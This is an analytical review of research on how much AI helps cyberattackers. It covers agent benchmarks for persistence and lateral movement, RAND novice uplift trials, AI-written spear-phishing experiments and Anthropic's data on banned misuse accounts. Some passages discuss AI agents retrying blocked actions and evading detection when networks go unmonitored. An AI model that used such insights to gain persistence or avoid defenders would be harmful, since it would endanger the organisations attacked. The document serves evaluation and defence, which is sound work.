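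*CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether an agent that starts with limited access to a compromised machine can make that access last. After the agent has tried, the testers cancel its original credentials, restart services or reboot the machine, and check whether it can still get back in. They don't count a success if the agent damaged the machine's legitimate work.

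Five models, all run in the same simple scaffold, each succeeded on between 27.6% and 42.4% of the 203 main tasks in at least one of three attempts. The largest drop in success came early, when agents often wrote a valid file or setting but failed to get the operating system to adopt it. GLM-5.2, for example, wrote a valid file or setting in 58.6% of tasks but got the system to adopt it in only 43.3%.

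GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.4% in the simple scaffold and 44.8% in Codex, but the Codex figure leaves out 22 tasks that Codex's safety policy blocked on all three attempts. If we count those as failures, Sol succeeded on 81 of 203 tasks in Codex, or 39.9%.

In another 65 tasks, the targets were on separate machines, and the agent had to pass through a chain of systems to reach them, sometimes with credentials that worked only once or soon expired.

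| Model | Reached at least one target | Reached every target | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 33.8% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.7% | 33.8% | 27.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 33.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.7% | 23.1% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 38.5% | 15.4% | 10.8% |

The models fell short at different stages. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a first target as often as any model but reached every target in only a third of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better at moving from the first target to the rest, but it often failed to secure lasting access on them. A single figure for "lateral movement" would hide this difference, which a defender trying to stop an agent would need to know.

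These scores probably understate what the best models can do now. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model that Chen and colleagues tested, also failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. Both Astra models solved it, so they might do considerably better at keeping and extending access too.

### The missing defender

In most of these tests, nobody tries to stop the agent. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had software that automatically protected individual machines, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out.

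On 128 of their tasks, Chen and colleagues compared each model's results with the system's own security controls off and on. With the controls on, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 40.6% to 13.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 33.6% to 8.6%. When a control blocked an action, the agents often treated the block as an ordinary error and repeated the command with small changes. That repetition might attract attention on a monitored network. The controls in this test also did not adapt to the attack as a human defender could.

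A small risk of detection at each step can add up. Suppose each action has an independent 1% chance of leading defenders to remove the intruder. An agent would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of avoiding removal over 100 actions, and about a 13% chance over 200. An agent that works through a network by trial and error could take far more actions than that. In a test range without defenders, taking more actions uses more tokens but carries no risk of removal.

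Irregular's results suggest that the newest models have improved less at avoiding detection than at attacking. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a fast enough agent may not need to hide well. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would fit comfortably into a weekend, when a small company may have nobody watching its alerts.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading Zero Energy as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks without human help. Both views are reasonable because companies vary widely in how closely they monitor their systems.

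AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges. RAND, an American research institute, has compared AI agents with people in offensive tasks. After that comparison, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also concluded, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that relevant tests probably need active defenders. Such tests cost more, and their results are harder to compare because an agent might beat one team of defenders but lose to a more skilled team on the same network.

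### Why capability is not yet uplift

Developers use these results when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold for release, but a high score does not by itself measure uplift. AISI's Zero Energy results compare models with one another, not attackers with and without AI. An expert would take an estimated 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. That estimate gives a rough idea of how much faster an attacker could work with AI, but not of how many people would succeed without it.

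The Stanford trial compared professionals working without ARTEMIS with ARTEMIS working alone, so it did not test how much ARTEMIS would help a person using it. A beginner who could run ARTEMIS might gain a great deal, since it beat nine of the professionals and most beginners could not do that unaided. The tester who finished ahead of ARTEMIS might gain little from it, or might use it to search many more machines.

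Autonomous tests can also overstate what an attacker would gain. The Astra models ran with their cyber safeguards off, but most attackers would have to get past them or find another model. An attacker would also first need to get into the network, which AISI's configuration error made easier on Zero Energy.

But a model that fails alone may still be very useful to a person. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, so the test didn't measure what it could do with the industrial systems beyond. Someone who knew how to get past that point might have enabled it to continue. AISI says that human steering, a better scaffold or a larger budget could also improve results on Zero Energy.

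Low costs could produce uplift in scale even if the success rate on real networks is poor. At $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. If one in twenty succeeded, to take an invented rate, the attacker would get into about three networks. The price covers only the model, but an attacker with little skill and $10,000 could not previously have bought 60 serious attempts.

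## Trials with people as attackers and as phishing targets

Measuring uplift requires trials that compare people who have AI with similar people who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these human uplift studies and note that they increasingly inform decisions about how to govern and deploy the most advanced models. In some cyber trials, participants act as attackers and try to break into practice systems. In others, participants are the targets, and researchers count how many fall for a phishing email.

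### Novices and technical users with a chatbot

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete operation.

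RAND gave half the participants access to AI models and gave the other half no access. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. The participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the advice themselves. Both groups included novices and more technical people, some of whom had a background in security.

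Novices' completion rate on the easiest chain was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it, and technical participants' rate was 5 points higher. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. RAND's estimates of how much AI helped people complete a chain were generally not statistically significant, so differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance.

Che and colleagues had already split each attack into sensible steps for their novices, who got further with models' code than with the internet alone. RAND's participants had to get through a whole operation. The two results are consistent if chatbots of that generation were better at supplying the pieces of an attack than at helping a beginner get from one piece to the next.

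The novices' gains were largest on the opening questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or enough encouragement, to carry on. This early help can raise the completion rate by itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the novices get past the opening questions without AI and three quarters do with it, and 40% of those who get past them finish in either group. AI then raises the completion rate from 20% to 30% without giving any help after the opening questions.

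It is hard to tell from such results whether AI also helps later in a chain. If AI helps weaker participants get through the opening questions, the people who reach the later ones with AI will be less able, on average, than those who reach them without it. AI could then be helping them a good deal even if the two groups had similar results on the later questions.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so they may understate how much time AI saves. The few novices who succeeded without AI were probably the strongest, and they are being compared with a broader group who succeeded with it.

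Half of the participants with AI had at least one query refused. Of these participants, 40% needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models that sometimes refuse. Someone using a model that never refuses might have gained more.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI made no difference. A result that misses this threshold can mean that the effect is small, or that the trial was too small to detect it. The way to tell is to look at the range of effects that fit the data. If *n₀* people without AI succeed at rate *p₀* and *n₁* people with AI at rate *p₁*, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift is approximately

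*p₁ − p₀* ± 1.96 × √[ *p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n₀* + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n₁* ].

Suppose half of RAND's participants were novices, about 39 in each arm, and 30% of them finished the easiest chain without AI and 48% with it. The split and the 30% are assumptions; the 18-point gap comes from the trial. The 95% confidence interval would then run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. That result would be consistent with AI having no effect, but also with AI more than doubling the share of novices who finish.

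Statistical power is the chance that a trial will produce a significant result when the effect is real. Under the same assumptions, a true 18-point uplift would reach significance only about 37% of the time. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which would take about 114 novices in each arm. Detecting a true 5-point uplift from the same starting rate would take almost 1,400 in each arm.

Showing that novices gain more than technical participants is even harder. RAND's two estimates differ by 13 points, but the uncertainty in both carries over into the difference. With 39 people in every group, the interval for that difference would run from roughly −17 to +43 points. The trial therefore adds little evidence that AI brings less skilled people closer to skilled ones, though it may well do so, as RAND says other studies have found.

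For the harder chains, the trial gives fairly good evidence against a large uplift. If none of the 78 people with AI had finished one, the true completion rate for people like them would very probably be below 4%. A few did finish, so the upper limit is somewhat higher. The trial can't exclude a small uplift, though. If AI raised the success rate from zero to 1%, a trial with 78 people in each arm would usually produce one success or none, but 10,000 people trying the same attack would produce about a hundred.

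Uplift trials in biology have run into the same limits. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial of 153 novices doing laboratory work. Only 5.2% of those using AI (about four people) and 6.6% of those using the internet alone (about five) finished the full set of tasks. The interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 points, so AI could still have nearly doubled the success rate.

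*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, some of which were much smaller. In 2024, Anthropic found no significant uplift in a three-arm trial of 30 experts. If each arm had ten people, even a rise from two successes to six would normally not have been statistically significant. Small trials can still detect very large effects. In another of these studies, 57 novices working at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. A report of "no significant uplift" is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the trial and the smallest effect it could reliably have detected.

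### The same challenges, given to agents

In June 2026, a month after publishing the trial, RAND published a re-test in which Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, and the model use cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes stopped responding. Participants in the trial had eight hours, and almost none completed the harder challenges.

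RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code now has access to capabilities that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025. But this time RAND tested only agents, and no novices operated them. The researchers knew that the challenges were solvable and could recognise a stalled process, while a beginner might give up or stop the agent too early. The lack of a new control group is a smaller problem, because the first trial shows roughly how people did without AI. On the harder chains, the change from almost no successes to complete success is far too large to be due to chance.

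Between the studies, an agent replaced the chatbot and the models were newer, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Testing Opus 4.1 in Claude Code and Opus 4.6 as a chatbot would separate the two effects, and giving novices each of the four combinations of model and interface would also measure uplift.

If the chatbots' main weakness was guiding people from one step to the next, I would guess that the agent's share is large. But newer models have also become much better at AISI's self-contained challenges, so neither the agent nor better models are enough of an explanation alone.

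Reusing the challenges allowed a comparison with the trial, but the newer models' training data may have included explanations of the vulnerabilities. In one case, a model also built on progress another model had already made on the target, which saved time and money, so a fresh attack might have taken longer. Sperisen and colleagues consider this a danger in itself, since an agent could also build on an intrusion that a company had only partly cleaned up.

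They also point out that tests without defenders leave out any help AI gives the defence. RAND's expectation that unskilled novices can attack many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now" therefore goes further than the re-test supports, though it is plausible for systems that nobody monitors. The models in the re-test have since been succeeded by several newer ones, so the result, if anything, understates what current models can do.

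NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges, provides a larger comparison of people using agents with people working without them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the 120 AI-agent teams, which were overseen by people, completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than the 958 human teams. The large number of teams makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not make up for the lack of random assignment. Teams that entered with a working agent may have been more skilled or better prepared to begin with.

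### Spear phishing and 101 volunteers

Attackers can also steal credentials by phishing, which means sending a deceptive message to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to its target. Anthropic has found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations, but phishing is easier to test on people than most other parts of credential theft because researchers can send an email and count the clicks.

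*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the study was about phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks.

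The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group received a generic email, and another received an email written by human experts that offered work on a research project. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for public information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to draft an email. In one of these two groups, a person could correct the tool's work before the email went out. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

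The published percentages match the counts below, which are used to calculate the intervals. The paper's text reverses the sizes of the two AI groups (25 and 26), but its click rates fit only the sizes shown here.

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 36–71% |
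| AI with human corrections | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The tailored emails clearly did better than the generic one. Heiding and colleagues also concluded that AI performed "on par with human experts", but the interval for the difference between those two groups is wide, running from 28 points worse for AI to 27 points better. Their power calculation assumed a large effect and gave a target of around 100 to 125 participants, which was enough to distinguish 12% from 54%. They would have needed about 380 people in each group to reliably distinguish 54% from 64%.

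A formatting error also complicates the human experts' result. In 11 of their 24 emails, the link accidentally covered the last 25 words of the message as well as the words it was meant for. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who received the email as intended. The numbers are too small to show that the error caused the extra clicks, but the difference makes the experts' overall click rate of 54% an unreliable benchmark for human skill.

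AI-written emails could be much cheaper than human-written ones, even if they were no more persuasive. The researchers did the tool's work by hand for four targets and took an average of 34 minutes per target. The automated process cost about four cents an email. The uplift is mainly in speed and scale.

Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In their most favourable scenario, a phisher in a low-wage country would make $338.60 an hour with AI, after subtracting the wages of an ordinary job, while a human expert would make $6.10. This comparison assumes the expert spends 30 minutes on every email, but in the experiment all 24 people in the human expert group received the same one. Spreading the 30 minutes over 24 recipients gives 75 seconds each and raises the expert's profit to about $273 an hour, which removes most of AI's advantage.

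The researchers acknowledge that one email can suit a small group with something in common, such as students, but is unlikely to suit a large and varied one. The economic case for AI is therefore strongest when every target needs a different message.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues published the experiment in a journal in June 2026 as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*. The number of participants and the click rates are unchanged, so the later date does not make the paper evidence about newer models.

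### Where "54% against 12%" comes from

Microsoft (2025) brought these results to a much larger audience in its yearly Digital Defense Report. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes it as reporting click rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* adds Microsoft's claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All three figures appear in the abstract of the 2024 experiment, so they almost certainly come from it.

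The "standard attempts" were one email sent to 26 people. It greeted the recipient as "Dear Researcher" and advertised an eight-week, $320 workshop. The researchers had toned down real spam until email programs stopped blocking it. The human experts and the AI tool offered research opportunities instead, which a student has more reason to look into than an expensive course. The 42-point gap therefore reflects the different offers and the tailoring as well as any skill in the writing.

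In the experiment, emails by human experts and emails by the AI had the same 54% click rate. This result does not support the comparison between AI and human phishing attempts in PC Gamer's headline.

The multiple of 4.5 is also imprecise because only three people in the generic group clicked. If three more had, it would have fallen to 2.3. The data are consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 14. Microsoft's figure comes from a small experiment with 2024 models, not from measuring phishing in its customers' inboxes.

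### Older adults

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. They worked with Reuters journalists, one of whom helped recruit and interview participants. The researchers used several chatbots to write the emails and sent 268 in total, between one and three to each volunteer. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, so about 4.5% of the emails led to a click.

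They describe these twelve people as "compromised", but clicking took them to a page explaining the study, and nobody lost a password or money. Even in a real scam, a person can fall for a message and still be protected later. One of the twelve, a retired 85-year-old doctor, said he had recently come close to losing money in a scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the AI's emails worked better than human ones. The 11% here and the 54% in the earlier experiment also do not show that older people are harder to deceive than students, because the earlier AI emails drew on research about each recipient, and the people, offers and instructions differed too. The older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which the researchers think may have made them more careful.

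The results by model are weak evidence too. Eight of 91 emails from Meta's models led to clicks, as did three of 83 from Grok, one of 22 from Claude, and none of DeepSeek's 40 or GPT's 33. Even with a true click rate of 7%, 40 emails would produce no clicks about one time in twenty. The models also wrote different emails, and one email may have had a more tempting subject.

### Thousands of university employees

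A field experiment with 7,700 people removes much of the uncertainty that comes from small groups. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, started with only the recipients' email addresses. They searched the web for each address, collected personal information from the results and had a model write a tailored email. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), a company blog post, the recipients were employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany.

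Tailoring the emails more than doubled the click rate compared with generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the study, gives the increase as threefold in its headline and as a factor of 2.4 further down. Phishing Tackle, a security company, puts the cost at about three US cents an email, which would come to roughly $230 for all 7,700 people.

Chance affects the result much less in a sample this large. If the researchers had compared two equal groups in which about one person in ten clicked, the margin of error on the difference would have been 1.3 percentage points either way. The result is also more relevant to ordinary workplaces than that of the 2024 experiment, whose volunteers had told the researchers what they worked on. But it measures the benefit of personalising an email, which a human could also do, though AI makes it affordable to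 personalise emails to thousands of people at once.

*Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024) describes an earlier and more direct comparison of AI and human writers, which ran for eleven months on roughly 9,000 employees of a large university. The emails imitated lateral phishing, in which the message comes from inside the victim's organisation. According to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026), the AI's emails were as effective as those by communications professionals. This agrees with the other 2024 study's result for human experts, and the university experiment tested far more people.

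More detail does not always make an email more believable. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails that GPT-4o had tailored to them. The emails used four levels of information. The first mentioned only the person's workplace, the second added their name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. For each email, participants chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

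The odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% with each level, so they were about 2.1 times as high at the highest level as at the lowest (1.28³). If, hypothetically, 20% of people would open the link at the lowest level, about 34% would at the highest. The rating for how convincing an email was rose by only 2.4 points out of 100 per level. Correct details that suited someone's job made an email more credible, but vague or wrong ones made people suspicious. An attacker whose tool confuses two people with the same name may do worse than one who sends a generic email.

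As emails became more personal, people who did not choose to open the link became less likely to report the email and more likely to delete it. This could hurt an organisation even if no more people clicked, because its security team relies on reports to warn everyone else.

These answers are weaker evidence than clicks because the participants knew that every email was simulated phishing and had supplied the personal details themselves. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field experiment would have meant sending deceptive messages about real colleagues to real workplaces. The survey helps explain why tailoring works, but the German experiment is a better measure of how much it changes behaviour.

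### From a click to a credential

Someone who clicks a phishing link usually still has to believe the page that opens and enter their password before the attacker has a credential. The attacker then has to get past any second authentication step and use the account before someone closes it. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a system, because modern security software checks links and blocks automatic downloads.

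A higher click rate may not increase stolen passwords by the same proportion. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people click on a generic email and 40 of them enter a password. A tailored email gets 240 clicks, but the extra 140 people are more cautious and only 28 of them enter a password, which brings the total to 68. Clicks have risen by a factor of 2.4 and stolen passwords by a factor of 1.7. Stolen passwords could also rise more than clicks if a tailored email made people trust the page more.

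Researchers can measure whether people try to log in to a phishing page without collecting their passwords, since a test page can record the attempt and discard what they typed. The university in the lateral phishing study had a simulated phishing system that separately logged whether people opened an email, clicked the link and entered login details. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues sent everyone who clicked to a survey and listed what happens after the click as a question for future work.

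To estimate profits, the researchers had to assume what share of clicks would earn the attacker money. They used marketing figures for the share of website visits that lead to a sale, with low, middle and high values of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. For 1,000 of the AI's emails at a 54% click rate, these assumptions imply about 3, 13 or 43 paying victims. The highest estimate is about 13 times the lowest, while the statistical uncertainty in the click rate is only about a factor of two.

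## What banned accounts asked for

Trials and capability tests show what people and agents can do with a model under conditions that researchers choose. Usually only the provider can read what attackers ask for in practice. Guru and colleagues studied the requests from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Their figures show which parts of an attack these people wanted help with, but they are much weaker evidence of how attackers in general use AI or how fast the danger is growing.

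### From an account to a list of techniques

Anthropic's team that investigates misuse gets leads from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned, and kept those with enough detail to identify particular techniques. They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. The 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. The median account had 16 techniques.

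Selecting for detail probably raised that median, because an account that ran for months leaves much more to classify than one that Anthropic closed after two requests.

An observation means that someone sought Claude's help with a technique. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which used the first 11 months of the data, this includes both having Claude write code for the technique and having it carry out the technique as an agent. Asking for a program that collects files from other people's computers would presumably count as data collection, even if the person never ran it on a victim.

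### Mostly building tools

The most common requests were for help making and hiding malicious software. Most accounts fall into several rows of this table, and the first row includes the third and fifth.

| What people used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Defence evasion of any kind | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
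| Disabling or interfering with security tools | 54.9% |
| Privilege escalation and impact (damage such as encrypting files) | 22.5% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports the number of accounts behind two of these shares, 560 for malware and 54 for lateral movement. Lateral movement makes up an even smaller share of all observations, 0.7%, because accounts that used it usually used many other techniques too. The share of accounts better indicates how many people asked for it.

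Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are much less likely to use models for decisions inside a network than for preparation. This is true of the 832 banned accounts, but it doesn't show that attackers inside a network preferred to work without AI. Many of the account holders may never have got into a network, and Anthropic may have banned others before they did. If only 100 of them got in, the 54 who asked for help with these decisions would be more than half of those who could have used it. The study also ended a month before Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, so later models may attract more such requests.

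Credential stuffing, in which attackers try leaked passwords on other sites, was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest. Credential dumping, which means extracting stored passwords or hashes from a machine, and the use of valid accounts to log in were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Anyone with a leaked list can attempt credential stuffing, but dumping usually requires control of one of the victim's machines.

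Some of these multiples may depend on very few accounts. Remote services, which let someone log in to and control another machine, were also three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts, but fewer than 12 accounts in the whole sample used Claude for them. If 11 did, one of them in a high-risk group of 15 to 25 accounts would be enough to produce the difference.

### How the risk score works

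Guru and colleagues rank accounts by the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers the person's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection, along with any intelligence about them. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm and which interface the person used. Programming interfaces and agentic tools such as Claude Code get the most points because they make it easier to automate an attack.
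- Impact (up to 30 points) covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, because they want to identify which cases deserve a defender's attention, including those where one part is missing or unclear. If someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to build working malware but investigators find no victim, the case may get no points for impact. Multiplying would then give it a total score of zero, below a clumsy attempt that did minor damage.

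| Invented example | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product, scaled to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Clumsy attempt, minor damage | 12 | 14 | 10 | 36 | about 5 |

Addition ranks the malware, which its maker could use the next day, above the clumsy attempt, whereas multiplication would reverse that order and lead investigators to ignore the malware.

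An account could reach 70 points without harming anyone. Guru and colleagues say that their scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed. The scores also don't measure uplift, because they include no baseline without Claude.

### Skill and breadth predicted little

Attackers' skill and the number of techniques they used, which security teams often use to judge them, were both weak predictors of the ARiES score. Because the score includes points for skill, Guru and colleagues removed those points before comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. The top-scoring actor, a state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

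The number of techniques people used was also only loosely related to their skill. Anthropic reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company sees this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but asking for help with a technique is easier than using it successfully, so a long list of requests doesn't show that an unskilled person could carry out the attack.

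The way accounts entered the sample may also have weakened the correlation between skill and risk. Suppose that, of 100 accounts, 40 belong to skilled people doing dangerous things, 40 to unskilled people doing nothing very dangerous, and 10 to each of the other two combinations. The correlation between skill and risk is 0.6. If investigators overlook 30 of the unskilled, less dangerous accounts because they don't stand out, the correlation among the remaining 70 falls to 0.3. Skill could therefore predict risk better among attackers at large than among these 832 accounts.

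Risk scores did not differ detectably by interface, even though the formula adds points for using Claude Code or the programming interface. Those points may be too few to matter, or people who used only the chat interface may have scored higher on other factors. There may also have been too few chat-only users to detect a difference, since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code.

Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But this finding may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues say that lateral movement and credential dumping carry the highest risk weight per account in their scoring. If accounts get points for these activities, those that feature them will tend to score higher, regardless of how much harm their owners did.

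### The rise in medium-risk accounts

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, chance could not plausibly explain a rise that large.

Almost all of these accounts were medium risk, though. Verizon reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts it examined (at most seven) rated high or critical. The rise was therefore mainly a move from low to medium, and a modest increase in scores could have caused it if many accounts were close to the boundary. For example, if scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of about 6 points would be enough.

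The techniques changed less. Account discovery, which means finding which accounts exist in a compromised system, rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Phishing fell by 8.6%, and the category that includes malware development fell by 12%. Anthropic interprets this as attackers applying AI deeper in their operations. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle and add that the low share of late-stage techniques remained stable over the year. If a technique occurred about 200 times in each half of the year, chance could easily produce a change of 9%. The fall in malware development is less likely to be due to chance because so many accounts asked for it.

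Better detection could produce the same trends without any change in the attackers. Suppose both halves had two low-risk attackers for every medium-risk one. If Anthropic became 2.5 times as likely to catch and document the medium-risk attackers, and no more likely to catch the rest, the medium-risk share of the sample would rise from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues accept that improved detection may have contributed. They point to the growth in requests for work inside networks as evidence that attackers changed too, but Anthropic would also see more of those requests if it got better at spotting them. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers to look for techniques associated with high scores, so the same problem will affect any comparison with later years.

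Claude also improved during the year. Because the vulnerability part of the score covers what the model could enable, the same request might score higher in 2026 than in 2025. That would be a real increase in danger, but caused by a more capable model rather than by different attackers or goals.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing only accounts found by a method that stayed the same all year, such as tips from outside partners. If the scores of these accounts rose as much as those of other accounts, better detection by Anthropic would be a much less convincing explanation. Outside reviewers could also re-score a random sample of cases without knowing their dates.

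### Accounts missing from the sample

The 832 accounts are a small and unusual selection. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 1.45 million accounts for all reasons in the second half of 2025. Most of those bans probably had nothing to do with hacking. The number of accounts banned for cyber misuse is somewhere between 832 and several million, so we can't tell whether the study covers most of the known cases or a tiny fraction.

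The sample of banned accounts excludes attackers whom Anthropic never caught, as well as those who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Skilled attackers may be especially good at avoiding notice, which would leave them underrepresented. But a very damaging attack is more likely to be investigated, which would tilt the sample towards serious cases. Which bias is stronger cannot be determined from the data.

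Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. This is very likely true, but ban counts are poor evidence for it. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans for all reasons in the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. That sixteenfold increase could reflect more users, better detection or stricter enforcement as well as more misuse.

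Anthropic also controlled every step of the analysis, from choosing the accounts and writing the summaries to designing the score and having its own model grade part of it. The company has mixed incentives, since alarming results support its case for strong safeguards but also show criminals using its product. Even an impartial company can make consistent errors, and outsiders cannot look for them without access to the underlying conversations.

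The data show that people sought Claude's help with every ATT&CK tactic and that at least 54 accounts used it for lateral movement. Because the sample may not be representative, we cannot conclude that 6.5% of all attackers who use AI use it for lateral movement.

### Verizon's reading of the same accounts

Verizon analysed nearly the same accounts as Anthropic but reached a calmer conclusion, that AI mainly automates and scales techniques defenders already know how to detect. It stresses that 99% of the accounts rated medium or low risk, while Anthropic stresses that 56% of those in the second half rated medium or higher. Both can be true because both figures include medium-risk accounts. Both analyses depend on Anthropic's selection and classification of accounts, so their agreement on basic findings, such as a typical account using 15 or 16 techniques, is not independent confirmation.

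Verizon does have independent evidence in its breach records, which come from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others, and cover successful attacks regardless of which AI model, if any, the attackers used. Of the 837 observations in Anthropic's data that concerned ways into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. In Verizon's records, however, phishing's share of the ways into breached organisations had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may be helping less experienced groups write better in their victims' languages without making their phishing more successful against organisations.

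The phishing experiments fit this reading in part. Tailored emails written by AI did about as well as those written by people, so a criminal group that already wrote good emails would gain mostly speed and scale. Phishing's stable share of breaches is also compatible with a growing number of successful attacks. If AI helped criminals double their break-ins by every method, phishing's share would stay the same.

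The two datasets also cover different periods. Verizon's breach records stop in October 2025, so they overlap with only the first eight months of Anthropic's study. Campaigns that attackers prepared with Claude in early 2026 could not have affected Verizon's figures.

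## Investigated cases of AI-assisted credential theft

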